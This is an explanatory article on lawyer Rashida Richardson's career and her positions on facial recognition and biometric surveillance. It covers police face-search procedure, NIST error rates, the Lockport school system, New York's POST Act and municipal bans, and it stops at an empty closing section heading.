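# Rashida Richardson's views on facial recognition and biometric surveillance regulation

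## Who is Rashida Richardson, and how do governments use facial recognition?

Rashida Richardson is an American lawyer and scholar who studies how governments use data, automated systems and surveillance technology, and how those uses affect civil rights. Her main work on facial recognition, software that compares images of faces in order to recognise people, is a 2021 survey of how public bodies use it and which laws constrain them. She has also worked on police databases, predictive policing and the laws that make police departments disclose their surveillance tools. (Representative Rashida Tlaib, who has sponsored bills in Congress for a moratorium on facial recognition, is a different person.)

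Facial recognition is a fairly small part of this work. *Policy Projects*, a list on Richardson's website, has three items under biometric technologies, which are systems that measure the body or behaviour to recognise people or infer something about them. One is the 2021 survey, and another is a 2020 chapter on face surveillance in schools that she wrote with Stefanie Coyle. The third, from 2018, has little to do with faces and concerns see-through scanners that the Transportation Security Administration tested on the public at New York's Penn Station. The rest of the list covers drones, gang databases, electronic privacy and police transparency.

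### From the New York Civil Liberties Union to City Hall

The dates matter because Richardson has worked for an advocacy group, a research institute, two federal bodies, a payments company and a city government, and not everything published during those years represents her views.

Richardson became legislative counsel at the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), the state affiliate of the American Civil Liberties Union, in January 2015, according to her CV, *Professional Experience*. She followed bills, drafted legislation and lobbied. She led the organisation's work on privacy, technology, surveillance and education, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile, *Rashida Richardson*. Her website lists NYCLU testimony from this period on drone regulation (2015) and in support of the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act (2017), a New York City measure to make the police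 disclose their surveillance tools. The testimony carries the organisation's name, so it is good evidence of the NYCLU's position but weaker evidence of Richardson's own views, though she evidently still counts it as her work.

From April 2018 to October 2020, Richardson was director of policy research at the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence. She wrote most of her work there with co-authors. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), written with Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford, is about how civil rights violations by police affect the data used in predictive policing systems.

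She then spent a year as a visiting scholar at Rutgers Law School and a senior fellow of the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic policy organisation. The fund published her *Facial Recognition in the Public Sector* in February 2021. This paper is the best evidence of Richardson's own views on facial recognition, because she is its sole author and the fund states in it that the views in its publications belong to their authors. However, much of it describes other people's laws and proposals, which she does not necessarily endorse.

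In July 2021 Richardson joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as senior policy adviser for data and democracy, a role that covered surveillance and government technology procurement, among other issues. Northeastern Law Magazine's *Richardson Moves from White House to FTC* reported that in February 2022 she moved to the Federal Trade Commission as attorney adviser to its chair, Lina Khan. There she drafted and edited statements, speeches and reports for other people to issue, so her influence on federal inquiries into biometrics is hard to trace.

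From April 2023 to December 2025, she was senior counsel for artificial intelligence at Mastercard, where she reviewed the company's AI products and led its AI policy strategy in several regions. Her CV lists no article or report on surveillance after 2022, when she and Amba Kak published an article on police databases. Her published positions on facial recognition therefore predate both the Mastercard job and her current one.

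Richardson has been senior adviser for technology and innovation in the New York City Mayor's Office since March 2026. City & State's *City Hall hires expert on AI and privacy* (2026) reports that she works under Julia Kerson, the deputy mayor for operations, and serves as a link to the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. The job description did not specifically mention AI policymaking, but a source familiar with the post told the magazine that the job would include AI. Nothing in the article indicates that she has authority over the police department. She also holds academic posts at Northeastern University and Worcester Polytechnic Institute.

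### How a police face search works

Facial recognition covers two different tasks, verification and identification. Face verification answers the question "is this person who they claim?", in the wording of ID Tech Wire's *Identification vs Verification*. The software makes one comparison, between a person's face and a stored image of the person they claim to be, as a phone does when it unlocks. Face identification answers "who is this?" by comparing an unknown face with a whole database. Richardson calls identification the most common use of facial recognition in law enforcement. A search of a million photographs makes a million comparisons, and each could wrongly match a stranger with a similar face.

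The New York City Police Department (NYPD) has run such searches since 2011 and describes the procedure in its published policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026). The department revised the policy in February 2026 to comply with an amendment to the POST Act. Some of what the public knows about these searches therefore comes from the POST Act, which the NYCLU supported while Richardson was its legislative counsel.

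A search begins with a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, such as a still from a shop camera that recorded a robbery. The detective sends it, with a case or complaint number, to a specially trained facial recognition investigator, who checks that the request fits a purpose that department policy allows. The investigator picks the most usable image and may crop it, rotate it or correct its brightness. The policy forbids any edit that would alter the person's features. If the picture is too poor, the detective can send more.

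The software then converts the face into a template, a set of numbers that represents its features. The National Sheriffs' Association's *Facial Recognition* uses the term "face print". (A draft of the NYPD's policy stated that its software used no artificial intelligence or machine learning. The NYPD dropped the claim from the final version after public comments about the lack of standard definitions for either term.) The software compares this template with those of the photographs in the database, which the trade calls a gallery and the NYPD calls its photo repository. Each comparison yields a similarity score. The software then produces a candidate list, which ROC's *Face recognition dictionary* (2018), a vendor's glossary, describes as the closest faces in the database, typically in descending order of similarity.

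Which faces appear on that list depends on whether the system requires a minimum score. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests this software, describes both arrangements in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) using a threshold, T. When T is above zero, the system returns only faces that score at least that high, and sometimes returns none. When T is zero, a setting NIST calls "investigation", the system returns the highest-scoring faces, however weak the resemblance.

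NIST measures two kinds of error:

- The false negative identification rate, FNIR(N, R, T), is the share of searches that miss a person who really is in the database. It depends on the number of people enrolled (N), the number of candidates that someone examines (R) and the threshold.
- The false positive identification rate, FPIR(N, T), is the share of searches for people who are *not* in the database that nevertheless return somebody.

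Raising T raises the first rate and lowers the second. Setting T to zero makes the second rate 100 per cent, because every search for an absent person returns a list of strangers. This setting is tolerable only if everyone who handles the list understands that it may not include the person being sought.

Under the NYPD policy, the investigator then compares each candidate with the probe image by eye, looking at features such as ears, hairline, scars and tattoos. The requesting detective runs a background check. Other facial recognition investigators review the candidate, and a supervisor decides whether to give final approval. If the supervisor approves, the NYPD produces a "possible match report", which must state that the match does not by itself justify an arrest or a warrant. The NYPD does not ask a court for permission before a facial recognition search because, it reasons, it obtained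 the images lawfully. It says it has never arrested anyone on facial recognition results alone.

### Where false matches arise

The hardest case is when the person in the picture has no photograph in the database. There is no right answer, but without a threshold the software still ranks someone first. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) addresses this problem. Modern databases often hold several photographs of each person, so its method checks where the top-ranked person's other photographs fall in the list. These should also rank high if the top candidate is the right one, but may be scattered far down if a single photograph happens to resemble the picture being searched. Researchers were still working on a way to tell these situations apart in 2025, which suggests that the top position on a list means less than a layperson might suppose.

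Poor images make matches less reliable. The sheriffs' association warns about subjects who are too far away, fisheye cameras, pictures of screens and anything that covers part of the face. In a 2019 evaluation, NIST found that the best algorithms, given good portraits and a database of 12 million people, failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1 per cent of searches. The software has changed since then. A more durable finding is that for at least 5 per cent of images, the right person often came first but with a score so weak that it was hard to distinguish from a false match. A threshold strict enough to exclude strangers would discard many of those correct matches, which gives investigators a reason to work without one.

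Facial recognition software can return only people whose photographs are in its database, so only they can be falsely matched. Richardson's brief criticises mugshot databases as badly maintained and says they often include people who were never charged with a crime. The supporting footnote cites a 1986 article by Kenneth Laudon on data quality in shared record systems, which shows how long the problem has existed but cannot establish the condition of any particular database in 2021. The NYPD's current rules meet part of the criticism by limiting its repository to arrest and parole photographs of people who faced criminal charges and excluding sealed arrests, though the repository can still include people who were charged but not convicted.

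Human review catches some errors, but it is difficult because the software selects faces that resemble the probe, so reviewers should expect to see innocent lookalikes. The NYPD's peer reviewers also receive a candidate whom a colleague has already chosen. Richardson's brief describes a stricter practice in some departments, where two analysts must independently choose the same photograph before anyone may use it as a lead.

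Live facial recognition runs the same kind of search on camera feeds in real time, usually against a watch list of people the system is set to find. It runs so many searches that even a low error rate can produce many false matches. Suppose a threshold lets through one false match for every thousand people who are not on the list. A detective who runs a few dozen searches a year may never see one, but a camera that scans 50,000 commuters a day will generate about 50 false alerts daily. If only a handful of wanted people pass by, most alerts will identify the wrong person.

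### The public uses in Richardson's 2021 brief

Policing is the first of five areas the brief surveys, and the one Richardson treats as most worrying. Her examples include police in Detroit and New York, who had used facial recognition on footage from private businesses' security cameras, and three British forces (London's Metropolitan Police, Leicestershire and South Wales) that had used it live on public cameras.

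Schools used the technology to control entry, take attendance and monitor exams. A Swedish high school tried it for attendance with the permission of students and parents, but the country's data protection authority still fined the school. The brief also mentions Lockport, New York, where a high school's security system provoked a statewide backlash. The Buenos Aires subway used facial recognition to check camera footage for people on a government watch list, and some public and affordable housing complexes in Detroit and New York used it to control entry.

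The immigration example shows how much the type of use matters. Customs and Border Protection ran a Biometric Exit Program that matched travellers' faces with their passport information, which is verification. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that arrests and deports people, claimed to limit its use to special agents investigating child exploitation and cybercrime. Richardson noted that critics alleged broader use, including surveillance to support arrests and deportations, and she cited a 2018 report by the advocacy group Mijente and two partner organisations. She did not say which account was correct. Both accounts describe the situation as of early 2021.

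The brief defines facial recognition broadly, including software that only detects a face, sorts people into demographic groups or tries to read their emotions, as well as software that identifies them. One of its examples is New York's transit system, which used display monitors that detected faces to deter fare evasion, a use that need not involve identifying anyone. A law written only for police identification searches would miss several of the uses Richardson lists. Most of the school and housing examples involve people who are not suspected of anything and cannot easily go elsewhere.

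### Police use in New York in 2025 and 2026

The NYPD now permits six kinds of facial recognition search. Investigators may try to identify suspects; missing people, victims and witnesses; the dead; people who cannot identify themselves; people under arrest who lack valid identification or seem to be using false identification; and anyone connected with an imminent threat to public safety. The searches for suspects attract the controversy, but police officials testified at a city council hearing in February 2025 that the department often used the technology for non-criminal purposes such as identifying the dead, according to citymeetings.nyc's summary, *Process for agencies to request facial recognition assistance from NYPD* (2025). At the same hearing, Council Member Yusef Salaam asked about the misidentification of people of colour. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Facial recognition technology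 and concerns about algorithmic bias* (2025), the officials acknowledged that past studies had found unequal error rates, but replied that the technology had improved and pointed to the layers of human review.

Department policy prohibits live facial recognition and using the technology to identify people in crowds or at political rallies. Outside law enforcement agencies can request a search for an active criminal investigation, but the department may not share the information to further immigration enforcement.

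The NYPD's compliance with these rules is disputed. The policy prohibits comparing a probe image with photographs from outside the repository unless senior officials approve it in a specific case. In an August 2025 letter about POST Act violations, the Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, alleged that the NYPD had in some cases made outside comparisons despite those limits. The 2023 policy quoted in the letter required approval from the chief of department, the chief of detectives *or* the deputy commissioner for intelligence and counterterrorism. The February 2026 version replaces "or" with "and", which on its face requires all three to approve.

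## Is Richardson's objection to errors and racial bias, or to surveillance itself?

Richardson objects to both, but her case depends more on the harms of surveillance itself. The accuracy argument is that facial recognition software misidentifies some groups more often than others, so members of those groups face more false accusations. The surveillance argument is that the technology does harm even when every match is correct, because of who is on the watchlist, whom the cameras watch and who makes those decisions. More accurate software would weaken the first argument but might strengthen the second, since an unfair watchlist does more damage when the cameras reliably find everyone on it.

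In the 2021 brief, which she wrote alone, Richardson rarely makes the accuracy argument herself. She mentions unequal error rates mainly as a reason other people give, for instance when they propose to stop landlords from making tenants use face-scanning entry systems. Her own criticism of bias is about databases, and she calls many of those that police search "significantly biased, error-ridden, or misleading". Most of the other evidence comes from work she co-wrote.

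### The school cameras in Lockport

The most detailed case is Lockport, a city in western New York. In 2014 the state's voters approved a $2 billion bond for school technology. Many districts spent their share on laptops or better Wi-Fi, but the law also allowed "high-tech security" projects. In 2016 the Lockport district proposed spending $3,810,833 on a system of cameras, wiring and servers that would recognise faces and objects in live and recorded video, reportedly to prevent school shootings.

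In *Bottom-Up Biometric Regulation*, Coyle and Richardson describe how little the public had to do with the decision. The district held its required hearing midway through the summer break, and nobody commented. It certified that it had consulted everyone the law required, though the president of the local teachers' association later said it had not consulted teachers. A state board approved the plan in November 2017. Criticism began only in February 2018, when the local newspaper reported on the software and a parent, Jim Shultz, attacked it in his column there. More than a hundred residents signed his petition for a pause. The school board awarded the installation contract anyway, and the district switched the system on in January 2020 without telling parents and pupils beforehand.

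None of these complaints depends on how well the software worked, and neither does Coyle and Richardson's central charge that the district treated a speculative risk to pupils as an established fact and then bought an unproven product to deal with it. They accept that worries about school safety are legitimate. Lieberman (2020), in *New York Banned Facial Recognition in Schools. Will Other States Follow?*, reports that the superintendent, Michelle Bradley, said the district had conducted a rigorous review and the system gave pupils an extra layer of security. The same article undercuts her defence by reporting that several executives of companies that sell security to schools had admitted they did not expect their products to prevent shootings.

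The charge also applies to some extent to Coyle and Richardson. They predict the system will probably undermine pupils' rights, but they name no pupil it had harmed in its few months of operation. Coyle also worked for the NYCLU, which campaigned against the system and sued the state education department over it, so the chapter is partly a campaigner's account.

The accuracy argument enters the chapter through Connor Hoffman, a local reporter who filed repeated requests for public records. He obtained figures indicating that the system was 16 times as likely to misidentify Black women as white men. The ratio is striking, but it does not show how often mistakes happened. If the software wrongly flagged one white man in 100,000 scans, it would wrongly flag one Black woman in 6,250. If it wrongly flagged one white man in 1,000, the figure for Black women would be about one in 60. The first rate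 would mean a rare false alarm in a small district and the second would mean frequent ones. Coyle and Richardson do not give the underlying rates. (The vendor, SN Technologies, strongly disputed a separate report by VICE News that it had misled the district about accuracy and racial bias.)

They also worried that the system would aggravate unequal discipline. In the 2015–16 school year, Black pupils made up 12.3 per cent of Lockport's pupils but more than a quarter of those suspended out of school. Coyle and Richardson link the danger to inaccurate and biased software, but accurate software could cause problems too. In a hypothetical example that is not in their chapter, a district has 1,000 pupils, of whom 123 are Black. It has suspended 100 pupils, 25 of them Black, and puts all 100 on a watch list. The list then includes about 20 per cent of the Black pupils and under 9 per cent of the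 others. Software that identified everyone on the list and nobody else would reproduce that disparity exactly. Judging whether the disparity is unjust would require knowing why the pupils were suspended.

Lockport ruled out such a list before the system went live. In September 2019, after state officials raised privacy concerns, the school board barred all pupils from the database and limited it to people flagged as threats, such as sex offenders, according to Biometric Update's *School district to trial face biometrics with no students in database*. With no pupils in the database, any match to a pupil would be false, but the cameras would still scan every child. The NYCLU said its concerns remained. Several trustees complained that the change made the system less effective, and about half a dozen parents contacted the board's president with questions, including whether it compromised safety.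 Local opinion was evidently more divided than Coyle and Richardson's account of a community fighting back suggests.

### New York's school law

The legislation that grew out of Lockport drew on both arguments. In March 2019 Monica Wallace, a member of the State Assembly whose district borders Lockport, introduced a bill for a moratorium on schools buying or using biometric identifying technology. It covered fingerprints, voices and gait as well as faces. The bill ordered a state study of whether the technology misidentified some groups more often, and of how long schools would keep the data and whether they might share it with the police.

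The Assembly passed the bill on the last day of the 2019 session, but the Senate did not take it up. Both houses passed an amended version in July 2020. Governor Andrew Cuomo signed it on 22 December, as the ACLU's *New York Creates First-in-the-Nation Moratorium on Facial Recognition in Schools* (2020) announced. By then Lockport had recovered its costs from the state. Shultz put the spending at $2.7 million, well below the original proposal.

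Richardson's brief describes the moratorium as lasting until 2022, but July 2022 was only the earliest it could end, because the education commissioner also had to authorise the technology after the study. While it was in force, Miguel and Schwarz, in *NY is Ignoring the Ban on Facial Recognition in Schools*, accused state officials of disregarding it. The two NYCLU staff members found that in two years a state board had approved at least 16 proposals with products from Avigilon, a camera company that also sold software for matching faces to watch lists. They had evidence that purchases were approved, not that schools had scanned faces, but the moratorium covered purchases too. Avigilon had at times denied that its tools were facial recognition.

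In September 2023 the education commissioner, Betty Rosa, replaced the moratorium with an indefinite ban on facial recognition in schools. Her order left districts to decide about other biometric technologies, such as fingerprint readers.

### Who is on the list

Richardson criticises mugshot databases for bad record-keeping, which police could fix by deleting photographs. Another problem is that Black and Latino people are over-represented in the databases. Richardson mentions this as a reason some advocates and researchers want to bar face searches of mugshot databases, but does not say whether she agrees.

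Deleting bad records would not remove the second problem, because the database would still be skewed even if every photograph were correctly labelled. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) cites a 2020 ACLU study that found that police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for minor crimes, and that Black people's faces are therefore more likely to be in the databases.

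A skewed database can also skew the errors. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes an ACLU test in which Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. A disproportionate number of the 28 were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80 per cent instead of the 99 per cent Amazon recommended for police work, and that the ACLU's set of mugshots might have been biased. The second point may excuse the software, but it does little to defend police use of it, because police mugshot databases could be biased too.

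Richardson made a version of the surveillance argument as early as 2018, about a technology that does not recognise faces. Richardson and Stanley (2018), in *TSA Tests See-Through Scanners on Public in New York's Penn Station*, discussed scanners that detect body heat and look for places where a hidden object blocks it. They expected many false alarms, since travellers carry money belts and wear back braces and medical devices. These false alarms would tempt the government to demand sharper images, which would reduce errors but reveal more of people's belongings.

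Richardson and Stanley also objected that the operator could choose whom to scan. They called this a "virtual stop-and-frisk", after the police tactic of stopping and searching people on the street, which heavily affected Black and Latino people. The operator would have that choice even if the scanner never made a mistake. Richardson worked for the NYCLU and Stanley for the ACLU, and they published the post on the ACLU's website, so it also reflects their employers' position.

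Richardson took the argument furthest in a September 2020 essay for Future Tense, *It’s Time for a Reckoning About This Foundational Piece of Police Technology*, written with Amba Kak, then a colleague at the AI Now Institute. They distinguished two kinds of police database. Investigative databases help solve crimes that have already happened. Criminal intelligence databases list people who might commit a crime, and are subject to fewer legal safeguards.

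Gang databases are Richardson and Kak's main example of the second kind. Without clear rules, an officer might add someone for making a hand sign in a photograph or spending time in the wrong place. Richardson and Kak reported that 99 per cent of the people in the NYPD's gang database were Black or Latino. In London, young Black men made up 78 per cent of the police's "Gang Matrix", though the police attributed only 27 per cent of youth violence to them. Police often share the gang label with schools, housing authorities, immigration agencies and employers.

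Richardson and Kak named such tools in *Suspect Development Systems* (2022). They define a suspect development system as an information technology that governments or private actors use to manage a vague social risk, such as violence or corruption, and that exposes the people it singles out to more suspicion and harsher treatment. Their opening example is from Phoenix, Arizona, where police arrested a group of protesters in October 2020 and secretly entered them in the state's gang database as members of "ACAB". Police and prosecutors had invented this gang from the protest chant "All Cops Are Bastards".

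The example also applies to facial recognition, although Richardson and Kak do not say so explicitly. If police had loaded the protesters' photographs into a live camera system, a system that matched every face correctly would still have flagged them as members of a gang that did not exist. An audit that measured only error rates would have found no problem. This is why Richardson and Kak want reviewers to examine a system's legal, organisational, social and political-economy features as well as its technical ones.

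Richardson and Kak do not dismiss errors, however. People can also suffer because a database leaves them out. They quote a 2017 estimate that India's biometric identity system, Aadhaar, prevented more than 10 per cent of cardholders in one district from buying their monthly food rations. *Databasing Marginality & Enforcing Discipline*, their summary of the article, mentions facial recognition only briefly. It suggests that their framework could help governments discuss whether to ban or limit the technology.

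### Error rates and wrongful arrests

Defenders of facial recognition say the accuracy argument is out of date. In 2021 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warned that criticism based on data even a few years old could be entirely wrong. CSIS's *Facial Recognition Technology* also makes the fair point that critics sometimes cite studies of a different task, in which software guesses a person's sex, age or race.

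According to the Federation of American Scientists, the error rate in NIST's test of matching one mugshot against a large database of mugshots fell to about a fifth of its 2020 level by 2025. In a database of 1.6 million mugshots, the best system missed about one correct match in 2,000, at a threshold where about one search in 300 produced a false match. In August 2026 the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in most scenarios of NIST's latest identification tests. Such a ranking shows which software is best overall but not whether it works equally well for everyone.

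Like the results of NIST's 2020 tests, these figures depend on good photographs. According to the federation, the system that was best at matching mugshots missed about one match in 500 on that task, but about one in 30 when matching pictures from a kiosk to visa photographs. Stills from security cameras can be much worse.

Large gaps between groups also remain. In NIST's data from March 2025, the top system produced 358 times as many false matches for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, a rate of about one in 50 compared with about one in 15,000. Across the ten best systems, the false match rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. The federation warns that small samples and wrongly labelled photographs may inflate some of these ratios, and the chief scientist of a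 leading vendor told the federation's researchers that the racial gap in practice is closer to 1.5 times. No one has comparable data for the poor-quality images that detectives often use. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but it is too early to say that it has closed.

Wrongful arrests have continued too. The federation counted at least nine documented cases in the United States by March 2026, most of them involving Black people. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported more than a dozen in June. A dozen known mistakes nationally is a small number compared with the 2,878 arrests the NYPD made with the help of facial recognition in its first five years of using it. But the true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, since some suspects may never learn that a face search led police to them.

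In several of these cases, police could have caught the mistake. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Police detained Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* (McConvey, 2026) reports her lawsuit's allegation that police there treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) covers a similar suit in Nevada, where officers' training and their reliance on private security systems are in question.

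In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed another such case to proceed. Alain Vizcay Osorio sued a detective in the city of Florence after police arrested him for check fraud in 2024. He later showed that he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Osorio's complaint states that the department's own policy treated matches only as leads, which would mean that the detective ignored a sound rule.

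The accuracy argument therefore still holds, but in a weaker form. The 16-fold figure from Lockport describes one product from several years ago and cannot show how current software performs, though NIST's newer data support the general concern. Her complaint about badly maintained mugshot databases has to be checked separately for each police force. Her objections to who gets listed and who decides do not depend on error rates, so technical progress has not weakened them.

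Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who served on a National Academies committee on facial recognition, accepts those objections but still wants police to have the technology. In a Duke University interview, *The Flip Side of Safety is an Attack on Privacy*, she ranks surveillance as the most critical issue, ahead of racial bias, but also says that society cannot do without facial recognition. Richardson's brief contains no such ranking or endorsement.

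CSIS also answers the surveillance argument, comparing facial recognition to the early no-fly lists, which stopped people from boarding aircraft, and recommending an easy appeals process for anyone wrongly affected. Richardson and Kak also cite the No Fly List, but as an example of a database that marks people as suspects because of what they might do in future. An appeal can help a traveller who shares a name with someone on the list, but it is much less useful to a person police have deliberately listed under a category as loose as "gang member", because there may be no clear fact to disprove.

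## Which rules has Richardson backed, and do bans and moratoria work?

Richardson has publicly backed laws that make police disclose their surveillance tools. She and 15 others also put their names to a 2019 call for a moratorium on facial recognition in policing, schools and other sensitive settings. Her 2021 brief surveys bans without calling for one. Bans have a mixed record. Police can get around loosely drafted ones, and some states have repealed or cut back theirs.

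### From disclosure to a moratorium

Richardson's early work on these laws was about secrecy. In March 2017 two New York City council members introduced the POST Act, which the NYCLU had helped to draft. In the NYCLU's press release *New Bill Holds NYPD Accountable for Surveillance Technology*, Richardson called the bill "a significant step out of the dark ages". She criticised tools for spying on mobile phones, seeing through buildings and following cars. When it testified for the bill in June, the NYCLU (2017) quoted her arguing that secrecy about such tools threatened democracy. Neither press release mentions facial recognition.

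The bill required the NYPD to publish an impact and use policy for each surveillance tool, covering its capabilities, the rules for using it and its likely effect on privacy. The public would have 45 days to comment on a draft. The police commissioner would consider the comments and issue a final version, and the department's inspector general would check that officers followed it. The procedure did not let the council or the public reject a tool. Even so, senior police officials called the bill "insane" at the June hearing and said it would give criminals and terrorists a roadmap for avoiding detection, as DNAinfo (2017) reported. The council did not pass it until June 2020.

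By 2018 Richardson was at AI Now and talking directly about facial recognition. That July, NBC News ran a story about police using it in real time, which Media Bias/Fact Check's *Facial recognition gives police a powerful new tracking tool* (2018) summarises. In her comment, which the AI Now Institute reproduced, Richardson asked for more transparency and a public conversation about which uses people were comfortable with and which "should just not be available". She evidently thought some uses should be off limits, but she did not say which or propose a law.

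The institute's annual reports were more specific. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018), which Richardson co-wrote with nine others, called for national laws with strong oversight and clear limits on facial recognition. It said communities should have the right to reject the technology and that "mere public notice" was not enough. By that standard, the POST Act could only be a first step, since it mainly offered notice and a chance to comment.

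A year later, Richardson and 15 co-authors called for a moratorium in *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019), whose recommendations also circulated as the AI Now Institute's *2019 AI Now Report* (2019). They asked governments and businesses to stop using facial recognition in surveillance, policing, education and employment until researchers had fully studied the risks and adequate rules were in place. They also asked states to extend biometric privacy laws to government. Illinois already let people sue companies, but not public bodies, for collecting their biometric data without permission.

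The same report called for one outright ban, on affect recognition in important decisions such as hiring. Affect recognition is software that claims to read emotions or personality from a face. This is the clearest support for a ban that Richardson has put her name to, but it concerns a narrower technology, and she was one of 16 authors, so her name on the report doesn't show whether she argued for the ban herself.

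In 2020 Richardson discussed facial recognition and predictive policing on a podcast with Danny Fortson of The Sunday Times. The episode listing includes the question of whether a ban was realistic, but not her answer. The 2021 brief neither repeats nor withdraws the call for a moratorium. It ends by describing the technology as "largely ungoverned" and advising policymakers to exchange information with their counterparts elsewhere. Since the brief's stated purpose was to give policymakers options, the omission of that call is weak evidence that she had changed her mind.

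### The options in the 2021 brief

Richardson sorts prohibitions by how much they cover. Unconditional bans apply to all government uses. At the time, nine American jurisdictions had them, and most let people harmed by a violation sue or claim damages. Sectoral prohibitions cover one area of public life, as New York's school moratorium did. Others target a single use, as in California, New Hampshire and Oregon, which had barred facial recognition on police body cameras. Some prohibitions were weak. For example, the privacy policy for New York's public Wi-Fi kiosks ruled out facial recognition, but city officials or the vendor could rewrite it.

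Another approach keeps facial recognition legal but restricts which images can be used. Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology recommended that police stop searching with artists' sketches or photographs of celebrity lookalikes, and set minimum standards for image quality. Several states moved to restrict searches of driver's licence photographs after it emerged that federal immigration agencies had searched them without the knowledge or consent of states or drivers. Limits on these searches matter because licence databases include many people who have never been arrested.

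General data protection law can also apply to facial recognition, mainly outside the United States. Britain's data protection regulator found that the law covers every face a live system analyses, even if the face matches nobody and the police soon delete the image. After a hockey riot in Vancouver, an insurance company offered police its facial recognition system to identify rioters. In 2012 British Columbia's privacy commissioner decided that using the system this way would need a court order. American biometric privacy laws mostly bind companies, but Richardson thought lawsuits under them might affect the police indirectly. Her example was a pending Illinois case against Motorola and Vigilant, which the plaintiffs accused of building a face search engine for police from millions of the state's mugshots.

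The brief's remaining categories are transparency laws, conditions on use, and government studies. London's Metropolitan Police, for instance, had to announce live deployments online and put up signs nearby. Studies often accompany a moratorium. A federal bill, the Ethical Use of Facial Recognition Act, would have required federal agencies to get a warrant until a congressional commission recommended rules.

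### How San Francisco's ban leaked

San Francisco became the first city to ban municipal use of facial recognition in 2019, but Richardson identified ways round the law. For example, a detective with a picture of a burglar may not run it through the city's own software. But if a neighbour's doorbell camera has facial recognition, the company that manages it can analyse the video and give the police a name. The city would then have received a result without using the technology itself, and the law exempts inadvertent receipt. Richardson concluded that companies could share information in this way without violating the ban, though a court might doubt that the police were receiving names inadvertently if a company supplied them regularly.

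The San Francisco law also did not prevent the detective from sending the picture to a federal agency or a neighbouring police force, which would run the search and reply with a name. As a third route, the sheriff and the district attorney could ask the city's Board of Supervisors for an exemption. This at least required them to explain to elected officials how the ban would obstruct an investigation or prosecution.

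Boston tried to close these gaps. Its council voted unanimously for a ban in June 2020, Democracy Now! reported. The law forbids city officials to use facial recognition or to obtain results from a third party by agreement or request, so a Boston detective could not ask a neighbouring force for them. As Richardson describes it, however, the law would still seem not to cover a company that volunteered a name.

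A Minnesota bill, *H.F. 3661* (Hopkins, 2026), would have gone further by barring state and local government from using the systems, directly or through a private company, and from using any information obtained from them. That would have dealt with the unsolicited tip, but police would have had to disregard a name even if it was correct and the crime was serious. The bill failed in a House committee on a party-line vote, the Minnesota House of Representatives reported.

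### The POST Act in practice

In the brief, Richardson relays a warning that the effect of transparency laws can depend on whether the officials responsible for oversight support them and whether outside groups are strong enough to apply pressure. She attributes the warning to others without naming them. New York has since been a good test of it.

The NYPD published its policies but told the public little. In the New York City Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022), the inspector general found that the NYPD had grouped related tools together in a way that limited public oversight. The inspector general also found that the facial recognition policy "largely complies" with the law but contains minimal information about how police use the technology, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance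 biometrics it deploys*. The NYPD could therefore satisfy much of the POST Act without telling people what they wanted to know. The Policing Project's *The Transparency New Yorkers Deserve* (2023) argued that the NYPD was still failing to comply more than three years after the law passed. In April 2025 the council tightened the law's wording and added reporting requirements, according to the Brennan Center, which led to the NYPD's revised policy of February 2026.

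Official oversight has been active but uneven. Through 2025, the inspector general had issued three assessments under the POST Act, one in 2022 and two in 2024. The NYPD had fully implemented 159 of the inspector general's 275 recommendations across all subjects and rejected 47, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026). The inspector general also investigated the gang database in 2023, three years after a coalition letter on Richardson's list of policy work sought an audit of it. Whether the letter influenced the decision to investigate is unknown. The NYPD accepted 11 of the investigation's 17 recommendations.

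Outside pressure has revealed more about individual searches. In the Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), defence lawyers described the case of Trevis Williams. A detective investigating public lewdness sent a surveillance video to the NYPD's facial recognition section, which found no match. A few hours later the detective recorded a possible match from a different unit, in the Intelligence Division. Police arrested Williams, a Black man who did not fit the description the victim gave. The lawyers did not know whether the second unit had altered the picture, searched other photographs or used different software.

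The letter also describes a case similar to San Francisco's, but within a single city government. In June 2024 a fire marshal told an NYPD detective that he had run a photograph through facial recognition and found a possible match. The marshal then helped confirm the person's identity with a driver's licence photograph. A judge later wrote that the fire department had done "what the NYPD could not". Jerome Greco of the Legal Aid Society had already told the city council about an instance in which the fire department used Clearview AI, a service that NYPD policy prohibits, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Jerome Greco, Digital Forensic Director of the Legal Aid Society* (2025).

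The POST Act helped here because the lawyers could compare what police had done with what the published policy allowed, but they learned about the police's actions from criminal case files. An appeals court has also ordered the NYPD to disclose surveillance contracts worth an estimated $3 billion, according to Biometric Update's *Appeals court orders NYPD facial recognition contracts made public*. The warning in Richardson's brief has held up well, especially the part about outside pressure.

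### Repeals and new laws

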